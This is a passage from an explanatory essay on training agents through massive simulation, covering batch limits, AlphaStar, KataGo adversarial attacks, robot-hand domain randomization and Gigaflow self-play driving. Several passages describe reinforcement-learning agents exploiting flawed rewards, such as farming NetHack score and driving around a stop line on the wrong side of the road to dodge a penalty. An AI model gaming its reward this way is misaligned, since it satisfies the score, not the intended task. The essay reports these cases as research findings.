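Other problems need far more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) covers bandits whose payoffs an opponent can set in any order. When T choices are split into B batches, regret is at least of order T/B, so a learner needs about √T batches to match the usual √T rate, or a million batches for a trillion choices. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) proves a similar bound for learners that describe each situation with d numbers. Over T steps of play, in games of H steps each, regret is at least of order dHT/B. In the hard case, the starting positions keep changing between batches.

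Allowing several rounds also doesn't guarantee that a reasonable number of samples will be enough. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems with d-dimensional linear descriptions and proves that, if the number of samples grows polynomially with d, the number of rounds must grow at least like log log d. Any fixed number of rounds is therefore too few once d is large enough.

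These are worst cases, and real games are usually easier. Dota's detailed rewards mark progress along the way, while the locks show no progress until the learner has found the right action. The theorems also don't cover neural networks trained with PPO, which use many more rounds than the bounds for simple problems require. Rerun went through 54,000 versions of its policy, and the Kinetix agents through about 3,700 rounds. A better algorithm might need fewer, but in a game built like the locks, no algorithm could replace the sequence of rounds with more copies.

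## What do more copies of the game fail to teach?

More copies improve an update only if their samples differ. The formulas for the critical batch size assume independent samples, whose errors cancel as the batch grows. But copies running the same policy may play very similar games, and their samples then share some error that adding copies does not cancel.

A standard formula shows how quickly this limits the gain. If the samples from any two of n copies have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average from

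n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent copies. With a correlation of only 0.001, 1,024 copies are worth about 506 independent ones, and 24,576 copies about 961. Twenty-four times as much simulation gives less than twice as much information, and no number of copies is ever worth more than 1,000.

The formula covers only the situations that the games reach, and the policy determines which situations those are. If a policy never builds aircraft or climbs back up a staircase, no copy of the game produces a sample of what would happen if it did.

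### Copies in lockstep

Some of the similarity comes from the way engineers run the simulator. On a GPU, they often start all copies together and let each one play only a few steps between updates. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) examines the effect on tasks such as StackCube, in which a simulated robot has 100 steps to put one cube on top of another. If each copy plays 25 steps between updates, the first batch of data covers only the first quarter of the task, the next batch only the second quarter, and so on. After four batches every copy restarts, and the fifth batch looks much like the first. The network keeps learning one part of the task while it forgets the others.

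Bharthulwar and colleagues timed how long PPO took to reach a 70% success rate with different numbers of copies. On StackCube, the gain from extra copies levelled off near 1,024. When a simulated humanoid robot had to carry a box to a table, training was much slower with 6,144 copies than with fewer.

Their remedy is to stagger the copies. Before training starts, the simulator advances each group of copies by a different number of steps, so every batch contains all stages of the task. This needs no change to the learning algorithm. With staggering, training time kept falling as they added copies, at every size they tested, including more than 6,000.

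The problem depends on how many steps each copy plays between updates. With four steps between updates, the final reward after 100 million steps of StackCube was 0.47 with synchronised copies and 0.70 with staggered ones. With 16 steps, both reached 0.72, and with 32, the synchronised copies did slightly better. Longer rounds of play could therefore avoid the problem, but training with rounds of 8 to 16 steps was two to three times as fast as with long ones.

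Staggering also made no clear difference when a simulated humanoid learned to walk. The robots fall and restart at unpredictable moments, so they drift out of step even without staggering. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* had already used a form of staggering, although Bharthulwar and colleagues think it helps less with walking than with long handling tasks.

### Six policies instead of one

Staggered copies are at different points in the task, but they all use the same policy. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, instead divided 24,576 copies among six policies. They built on SAPG, a 2024 method in which one policy leads and the other five follow. Each follower plays and learns in its own block of 4,096 copies, and the leader learns from the followers' games as well as its own.

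The leader might have chosen differently from the follower that played a game, so the algorithm has to weight the follower's samples. The weight w of a sample is the probability the leader gives to the action, divided by the probability the follower gave it. If the two policies differ a lot, a few samples get huge weights and the rest hardly count. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σw)² / Σw².

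The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted samples is 100. If one sample carries half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4.

In SAPG, some followers drifted far from the leader. On a task with a simulated robot hand, the Shadow Hand, the effective sample size was 2.2% of the actual sample size after five billion steps. Shitanda and colleagues added a penalty for followers that stray too far, which raised the figure to between 76% and 94%, depending on the penalty's strength. Identical policies would give 100% but explore nothing new, so the full method also rewards followers for behaving distinctively.

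The table gives the average final score on each hand task from five runs of 20 billion steps. Each task has its own scoring scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | One policy (PPO) | Six policies (SAPG) | Six policies with the added penalty and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hand | 10,661 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Allegro Hand | 10,439 | 11,989 | 14,421 |
| Regrasping | 0.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
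| Reorientation | 1.0 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Throwing | 15.7 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Reorientation with two arms | 1.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 |

On three of the tasks, a single policy had learned almost nothing after 20 billion steps. PPO's settings may explain some of that failure, because Beukman and colleagues found that smaller minibatches alone made PPO much better at robot-hand tasks with the same number of copies. The comparison between the last two columns avoids this doubt, and it shows that limiting the differences between policies clearly helped on four of the six tasks. On simple walking tasks, the results of all the methods were closer together.

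All of these tasks have dense rewards. Diversity among six similar policies may help much less when rewards are hard to find.

### Rewards that random play never earns

An agent that learns only from wins and losses needs to see some wins. In Generals.io, a player wins by moving an army onto the enemy's general, which starts at least 17 steps away on a full-size board. Straka and colleagues found that training directly on this board failed because an agent that moves at random rarely captures the general.

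Speed can't solve this. If one random move in ten continued the march, a march of three squares would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and a march of 17 squares about once in 10¹⁷. Even at the simulator's top speed of 42.8 million turns a second, 10¹⁷ turns would take 74 years. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the general, but they still shrink rapidly with distance.

Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart, then widened the range in stages to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 squares. The agent advanced once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. This threshold was low, but the agent only had to discover that capturing the general wins the game. It could then learn through self-play how to do so against a competent opponent.

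This solution works only if the builder can change the starting position and knows which change makes the game easier. Both conditions hold in Generals.io, where the solution requires little human knowledge.

### Rewards that point the wrong way

Frequent rewards can also lead an agent into a dead end. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, tested this in mazes where a simulated ball had to reach a goal. With enough training, ordinary PPO agents solved all the existing mazes, including the large one. The team then built a G-shaped maze where the agent starts close to the goal but is separated from it by a wall, so it has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The ordinary PPO agents never reached the goal in this maze.

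The agent that succeeded, in about 70% of attempts, had a controller that chose what to aim for and for how many steps, and a lower level that carried out the choice. The aims included moving in each of the four directions, and each aim had its own reward. The lower level therefore got plenty of practice at walking away from the goal, and the controller learned when that was useful.

In another test, agents fought a horde of zombies in a room with a temple that the zombies could not enter. The best strategy is to retreat to the temple when badly hurt and heal there for dozens of steps, which earns no immediate reward. The ordinary agents levelled off at about five kills, while the two-level agent kept improving.

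A two-level agent that learned from the task's reward alone did no better than the ordinary agents. The successful version also needed extra rewards, which researchers chose by hand. In the zombie task, a version that learned its own extra rewards was slower but ended up about as good, so a person does not always have to supply them.

### NetHack after 40 billion steps

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, combines both problems. The player descends through many randomly generated levels to recover a magical amulet, and a successful game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), winning is so rare that rewarding it alone gives the agent no usable signal. Researchers have usually instead rewarded the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Agents trained this way raised their scores but neglected winning.

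Because the score has no upper limit, an agent can keep raising it by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agents for uncovering new parts of the map. Each level's map is finite, so an agent eventually has to descend to earn more of this reward.

Matthews and colleagues trained several kinds of agent for 40 billion steps each, roughly the length of 400,000 to four million winning games. The comparison is loose because some actions, such as opening a menu, use a step but no turn of the game. Ordinary PPO entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top of the dungeon, in fewer than half its games. They think it had learned to always go down, so it never went back when it missed the entrance.

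Their own agent could combine five rewards in different proportions and change the mixture during a game. The rewards were for uncovering the map, going back up, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The agent regularly visited both branches and found a third, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. It learned more slowly than the others at first but overtook them after about five billion steps.

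Its advantage seems to have come from better exploration. Performance hardly changed when Matthews and colleagues varied how far ahead the controller took rewards into account, but it generally rose when they gave the controller more kinds of reward to combine.

All of these landmarks are in the early part of the game. Matthews and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, only humans had ever won NetHack. Longer training may still bring progress. Henaff and colleagues trained on the game's score for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks, and their two-level agent was still improving at the end. But a higher score is weak evidence of progress towards winning. So far, more play has mainly made agents more reliable on the early levels.

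### Why AlphaStar began with human games

In StarCraft II, a war game, each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands up to hundreds of units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions before the game was won or lost. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called the discovery of new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods".

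They explained this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Aircraft become useful only after a long, precise series of decisions to build them and then control them well, and random variation almost never produces the whole series. As in the G-shaped maze, the agent has to do worse for a while to reach a better strategy.

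AlphaStar avoided this by starting with human play. DeepMind trained a network to predict each player's next action, using 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. Without any reinforcement learning, this network ranked above 84% of players.

Reinforcement learning then started from the imitating network, and a penalty discouraged the agent from moving too far from it. DeepMind also summarised the strategy in each human game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following one of these strategies, drawn at random, so it kept practising strategies it might otherwise have dropped.

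In a smaller test on one map, an agent with no human data reached a rating of 149. The game's weakest built-in opponent rated 418, imitation alone 936, and the full use of human data 1,540. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in a game this complex without some prior knowledge. The test supports this only in part. Human data saved an enormous amount of exploration, but each run stopped at ten billion steps, so the test doesn't show how the agent without human data would have done with a thousand times as much play.

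OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent reached a high level without learning from human games. OpenAI Five had detailed rewards, while the Generals.io agent had an easier starting position and a much smaller game. Even on the largest official board, 23 squares by 23, a Generals.io player has at most 4,761 actions to choose from each turn.

### A league of opponents

Self-play gives the agent opponents of the right strength, but their range may be too narrow. The agent can then cycle between strategies, as in Stratego, learning to beat its latest self at every stage without getting better overall. DeepMind compares this to rock-paper-scissors.

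The usual remedy is to play against all earlier versions, but this wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats easily. Vinyals and colleagues chose opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose p is 1 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. They would get about 7%, 36% and 57% of the games.

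DeepMind also trained agents to find weaknesses. "Main exploiters" trained against the current versions of the three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter's strategy could be easy to counter, as long as it exposed a flaw that the main agents could then correct. DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to the imitating network so that they would find different flaws.

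The league trained twelve agents at a time, three main agents and nine exploiters, and ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent. About three quarters of the 192,000 simultaneous matches therefore trained the main agents' opponents. In the smaller test, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play also produced a highly rated agent, but it lost more often to its own earlier versions.

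After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. It played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say that these matches do not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses."

Later results suggest that a league is not always necessary. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues trained only against the current policy and still beat the top human players. They did, however, find a cheap way to keep some of the skills that an agent might forget. For live play they used a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones:

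average after round t = 0.999 × average after round t − 1 + 0.001 × parameters after round t.

This average reflects roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. From round 4,000 onward, it was stronger than the latest network by a mean of 65 Elo points, though the lead had fallen to 32 points by round 39,000. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average retains skills against opponents that the latest network no longer plays. Averaging also smooths out abrupt changes between rounds, and their test does not separate the two effects.

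### OpenAI Five's 42 defeats

OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then played 7,257 games against the public. According to Berner and colleagues, it lost 42, or about 0.6%. The number of defeats isn't enough to tell whether the teams that beat it had found a repeatable weakness or simply had a good game.

The games also used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. The full set would allow about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of teams, 4.6 billion times as many as the 4.9 million possible with 17.

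At 45 minutes per game, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice come to about 500 million games, enough to play every possible matchup between teams drawn from its 17 heroes about a hundred times. With all 117 heroes, the same number of games would cover about one matchup in 40 million.

The agent wouldn't need to see every pair, because much of what it learns about a hero in one team applies in another. But practice with 17 heroes teaches nothing about abilities that only the other 100 have. The matches against OG and the public therefore show what vast amounts of play achieved with those 17 heroes, and give no direct evidence about the full game.

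### Beating Go programs by hand

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found a gap in self-play even in Go, where gaps should be harder to find because the game has no hidden information and no heroes to leave out. It did so by training a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the best-known attack on KataGo, the attacker leads it into forming a closed ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

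More search did not remove the weakness. The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to ten million passes through its search tree for each move, about 12,500 times as many as AlphaZero used in training. Search uses the network to judge positions, so it can repeat the network's mistake many times.

A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs. The weakness is therefore not unique to KataGo.

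Self-play can miss such a gap because it trains a program against opponents that play as it does. If the program never tries to surround a ring in this way, neither do its opponents, so it never practices defending against the attack. A billion more games of the same kind might not close the gap. A search aimed at one particular program found it, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for flaws in the main agents.

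KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the earlier attacker further. The resulting attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 passes per move.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer also added positions from that new attacker. The researchers trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 passes per move. This attacker used a larger, more oblong ring than the original attack.

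The defence helped. Attackers won less often than the original attack had against a KataGo without this training, and the paper suggests that the defence may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each round of training mostly covered the rings attackers had already built, and a different shape was enough to get past it. A human would find all of these shapes easy to handle, according to the paper.

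## Can robots and cars be trained the same way?

KataGo missed the ring attack even though its simulator applied the rules of Go exactly. Training robots and cars in simulation has the further problem that no simulator reproduces the physical world exactly.

A game program can return to any earlier position, and thousands of copies can run at once, each faster than real time. The program applies exact rules and works out the winner automatically, and nothing breaks when the learner plays badly. Some other work done on computers shares several of these properties, but practice on a physical robot has almost none. The robot can only practice in real time, each extra robot costs as much as the first, and someone has to pick up anything it drops.

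Robots also break. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes breakages as one of the main difficulties in testing a robot hand at OpenAI. Repairs took time and often changed the hand, so measurements from different weeks came from slightly different machines. Simulating the robot restores all the advantages of a game, except that the simulator's rules only approximate real physics.

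### A hand trained on many wrong simulators

The hand has five fingers that can move in 24 ways, which motors move by pulling on tendons. It had to turn a block in its palm to one given orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or succeeded 50 times in a row. OpenAI trained it with the system built for OpenAI Five, without modification. A pool of 6,144 processor cores simulated about two years of practice an hour. About 17,500 physical hands, running continuously, would be needed to practice at the same rate.

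The simulator modeled the robot hand only roughly. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. A policy trained in a single simulation like this learns to rely on the simulation's errors.

Domain randomization uses many variations of a simulator instead of one. At the start of every attempt, OpenAI's program chose new values for the physics. Friction ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value, masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times theirs, and the size of the block varied by up to 5% either way. The program also added noise to the observations, delays to the actions, slack in the motors and small random pushes. A policy that copes with all these variations may also cope with the real hand.

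The policy needs a memory for this, because the best way to turn a block depends on its weight, which is not one of the policy's inputs. After five seconds of handling, the state of the memory could be used to predict whether the block was bigger or smaller than average, with 80% accuracy. On the real hand, policies without a memory achieved medians of 3 and 3.5 rotations in a row, while the policy with a memory achieved a median of 13.

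Randomization made training take much longer. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice, or 1.5 hours of real time. With every randomization, it needed about 100 years of simulated practice, or 50 hours of real time, to reach the same skill. The table shows the results of ten attempts on the real hand for each version.

| Variation in the training simulator | Median rotations in a row | Best attempt |
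|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 50 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 45 |
| No variation in the physics | 2 | 7 |
| No delays, motor slack or random pushes | 2 | 16 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

The extra 97 years of practice did not improve the policy's performance in the original simulator, but without them the policy was useless on the real hand. Even the best of these policies performed much worse on the real hand than in simulation. It reached the maximum of 50 in more than half its simulated attempts, so the difference between 50 and its median of 13 on the real hand understates the drop.

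Extra hardware also helped more on the harder task. With eight times as many cores and GPUs, training reached a score of 20 about 5.5 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times in OpenAI's test of early Dota training. Doubling the hardware again cut the time to reach a score of 40 by a factor of 1.8. The larger gain fits McCandlish and colleagues' expectation that noisier tasks can use larger batches, although the hand experiment did not measure the noise.

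### Solving a Rubik's Cube

When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the 2018 policy on OpenAI's improved hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2. OpenAI had tuned the original ranges manually over several months, and nobody had retuned them for the new hand.

Akkaya and colleagues therefore automated the tuning. Their method starts with a single simulator whose settings match measurements of the real hand, so every setting has a range of zero width. Occasionally, a worker fixes one setting at the edge of its range, draws the others at random and lets the policy play. Once enough of these games have finished, the program averages the scores. It moves that edge outward a little if the average is above an upper threshold, and moves it back if the average is below a lower one.

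The ranges widen only as the policy learns to handle them. By the end, simulated gravity in the cube task varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams. Policies that trained on wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly.

The table shows the block task, with averages over 500 simulated attempts and ten real ones.

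| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as measured in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-set ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

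The two policies trained for two weeks had almost the same score in simulation, but one was five times as good on the real hand. A simulated score is therefore a poor guide to which policy will transfer. The breadth of the ranges was a better one. Akkaya and colleagues measured it as

H = (1/d) × Σ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ),

where d is the number of settings and the sum runs over all their ranges. H was 0.39 for the best policy and at most −0.35 for the one with hand-set ranges. The difference of 0.74 means that the best policy could handle ranges at least e^0.74, or about 2.1, times as wide on average.

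Randomization mattered even more for vision. OpenAI trained a second network to work out the cube's orientation from three cameras, using only computer-generated images. When the images always had the same lighting, colours and camera positions, the network's error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is no better than guessing. When these varied, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

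For the Rubik's Cube, existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to control the robot hand's fingers to make the moves. Training lasted several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,400 processor cores. It gave the policy about 13,000 years of simulated practice, 130 times as much as the 2018 policy had. OpenAI did not try to measure the cube's friction and springiness precisely, because it did not expect to capture them in a simulator.

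The best policy completed a full scramble, which takes 26 face turns and 17 flips of the cube, in two of its ten attempts. It got at least halfway in six. In these attempts, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the system read the angles from cameras instead, it got halfway twice and never finished. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%.

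The policy also adapted as it manipulated the cube. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. It had therefore been learning the properties of the cube it was holding, which helps explain how it could handle a real cube that differed from every simulated one.

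### Feet, fingertips and soft tissue

Walking transfers from simulation to real robots more easily than turning a cube in a robotic hand. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* trained a simulated four-legged robot on a single GPU in under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground, and the policies then ran on the real robot. A walking robot makes contact mainly at its feet, and a small error in where a foot lands seldom ruins a stride. A hand turning a cube makes and breaks contact at several fingertips at once, and a small error can make it drop the cube.

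The failures of OpenAI's hand show why it is difficult to transfer a policy from simulation to a real robot. A block's edge sometimes got stuck in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. With an eight-sided prism, the median number of rotations fell from 30 in simulation to 5 on the real hand. With a ball, the policy managed only a few rotations. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that they had not varied the settings that govern rolling, or that a rolling object is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand.

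Domain randomization can only vary what the programmer has put in the simulator. OpenAI trained its policy to handle objects without the robot hand's touch sensors because the simulator could not have reproduced their readings well. Each sensor measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip, and that pressure changes with air pressure, temperature and the shape of whatever the fingertip touches.

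Soft materials are even harder to simulate. A surgical robot works with stretching tissue, flowing blood and bending thread, often all at once. The most detailed simulation methods are often too slow for training robots, according to *CRESSim-Neo*, and general-purpose GPU simulators do not cover operations such as cutting tissue. Randomization requires more computation, because a policy that must handle many kinds of tissue needs more samples.

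### 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic

A car is easier to model than a hand because it is meant to touch only the road. The other traffic is harder to model, but self-play can supply it. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Gigaflow runs 38,400 copies of its world on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each.

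A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. That is about 9,500 years of driving, counting each road user's experience separately, just as OpenAI Five's 900 years a day counted each hero's. Renting the hardware cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run. The average speed was about 19 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for dense city traffic.

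Each agent had to reach a series of goals on a map. It received rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh driving. These rewards and penalties varied in size between agents, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Each agent could observe its own reward settings but not those of other agents, so it had to cope with all of these driving styles. This is domain randomization applied to driving behaviour instead of friction.

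The scale was necessary. In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, cars trained for 100 million steps crashed. After 10 billion steps, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every car did. Many skills appeared only between 100 billion and a trillion steps. As in Generals.io, the optimizer skipped samples with a small estimated advantage, which made up as much as 80% of the total because most driving is uneventful.

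Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax replay short scenes recorded from real traffic. The policy beat the best earlier system on each, including systems built for that benchmark alone. It collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. In their own analysis, the team attributed none of the nuPlan collisions and only five of the Waymax ones to the policy, because most began with a car already overlapping another object or with a simulated road user driving into it.

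The CARLA result is weaker evidence than the other two because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. The policy was not trained on the real-world maps in nuPlan and Waymax, but the traffic in those two benchmarks was still not fully human. The cars in Waymax followed paths that people had driven, but a simple formula set their speed, so no human driver reacted to the policy.

When every road user ran the trained policy at its most careful, a car drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures are not comparable, because the simulated cars shared the road with copies of themselves and received positions and speeds directly instead of recognising things with cameras. The team worked entirely in simulation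 and says that nobody should claim the method works in the physical world until someone has transferred a policy there.

### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, want to do that. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they used a similar method on a map of their city with 436 kilometres of lanes. They trained two kinds of network, a Transformer and a simpler design with a memory, for 8 to 10 days each on one GPU.

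| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| Network parameters | 6 million | 0.64 million | 0.60 million |
| Driving score on CARLA's test routes (out of 100) | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Share of each route completed | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

Sisask and colleagues changed the map, the network and the rewards as well as the amount of practice, so the gap does not show that Gigaflow's results depend on scale alone. The comparison between their own two networks is cleaner. Given the same time and hardware, the Transformer got about a tenth as much practice as the other network but had half its collision rate.

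Some of the low scores came from rules that differ between simulators. The Tartu simulator penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalised a car that had crossed the line but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed. About 84% of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA were of this second kind.

In the remaining 16%, the policy drove around the stop line on the wrong side of the road. It received no penalty because the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. A game's rules define the game, but a driving simulator's rules are an attempt to describe good driving, and a policy that trains for decades of simulated time has many chances to find the mistakes in them. Gigaflow seems to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way but had very few violations, which Sisask and colleagues could not explain.

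The driving policies also needed domain randomization to transfer between simulators. The cars at first took sharp bends at impossible speeds, until the team limited the tyres' grip. The team also made each car steer and accelerate up to 10% more or less than the policy commanded, without including this difference in the policy's input. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

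### Other people

Self-play teaches a driver to get along with copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 junctions where a car on a main road met one from a side road. No cars crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the team hid the lines that mark who must yield, the behaviour changed in only one case.

Two copies of one policy can avoid crashing by settling on any consistent habit. Traffic law and custom lead a human driver on the side road to expect the other car to keep going, but the simulator contained neither. The same policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians who were waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove behind them in 71% of cases and in front of them in 15%.

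In a two-sided game such as Generals.io, an unfamiliar style does not hurt the agent and may confuse its opponents, but in traffic both sides are worse off if they misread each other. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It proposes rewarding the policy for behaving like a large model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. Like AlphaStar's replays, this data teaches the policy what more self-play would not, in this case driving conventions rather than strategy.

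### From simulated traffic to a real street

Gigaflow's cars receive a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors can supply such exact information. Simulators that draw realistic camera images run far fewer copies than self-play requires, so *Pictura* draws only the outlines of lanes and vehicles from the driver's point of view, on the same chip that runs the network.

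*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains on simplified images, then adapts the network to real camera images. Each sample takes more computation because the images must be drawn and then processed by a network large enough to interpret them. This makes sample efficiency important again, so the paper replaces reinforcement learning with a more sample-efficient method, in which the learner drives and imitates what an already trained driver would have done in the same situation.

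The simulated physics of the car also needs work. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes a simulator that runs a million cars at once on one consumer GPU, 300,000 times faster than real time. It is this fast because it uses a less exact model of the car, and it relies on randomization to compensate. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps and calls its agents' dynamics homogeneous, although Gigaflow varied the size and turning circle of its vehicles.

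Policies trained in simulation have begun to reach real cars. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes such deployments as still limited, because most policies depend on inputs that only a simulator provides and on controls tuned to its physics. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a policy on a small fleet of cars. The policy trained by self-play in scenes taken from the developers' own driving records, without imitating the drivers, and its inputs included errors like those of the cars' real sensors. The developers demonstrated it in dense traffic on a city road. This shows that the transfer is possible, but showing that the policy is safe would require measuring its rate of incidents over a long distance.

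A car's incident rate on real roads can't be measured faster than real time. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one incident per 3 million kilometres, it would have to drive about 9 million kilometres without one. At 20 kilometres an hour, day and night, that would take one car 51 years, or a hundred cars about six months. Gigaflow simulated that distance in an hour and a quarter.

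### Simulators learned from recordings

Programmers can write rules for a rolling car more easily than for a crowd of pedestrians or the glare on a wet road. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, given the current situation and an action. This lets it pick up details that nobody knows how to write rules for. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining self-play with world models that generate camera images. They expect each step to need much more computation, but think more machines could keep the training time the same.

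Learned models also add computation that an ordinary simulator avoids, since the network must predict each simulated step. Their errors compound, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. If an error grew by 5% a step, it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

*FlowSim* (2026) reduces the work by not generating images. It predicts the internal signals that a driving system's network would have computed from the camera images, and takes the positions of the cars and the road from a conventional simulator or from recordings. The paper uses it to evaluate finished driving systems. This is less demanding than training one because a fixed policy doesn't learn to exploit the model's errors, whereas reinforcement learning rewards exploiting any error that raises the score, as it did at Tartu's red lights.

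The tests of *FlowSim* compared its predictions with real observations from 150 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. They used the recorded movements of the traffic, because there is no recording of what would have followed if the policy had done something the recorded driver did not do. A learner has to leave the recorded drivers' path to improve on them, so it would be practising in situations where nobody can check the model's predictions.

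## Can language-model agents be trained the same way?

An agent that works on a computer can train on a real one, so it needs no simulation of the physical world. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that edits files and runs programs. Developers can give it thousands of copies of the kind of machine it will later work on, and reset each copy after use. But training takes far more computation than it does for a game, and the coding agent often gets a score only at the end of a long task.

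### Attempts instead of games

A language model computes probabilities for the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first pre-train the model to predict human writing, then train it with reinforcement learning, where it serves as the policy. Each token it writes is an action, and one attempt at a task corresponds to one game. When the tokens spell out a command, the environment runs it and returns the result as text.

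Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. They write that in a typical coding task, the environment is a software project with some failing tests, and the prompt asks the model to fix the bug. The project sits in a sandbox, an isolated machine where mistakes do no damage. A grader, often a program that runs the tests, then scores the attempt.

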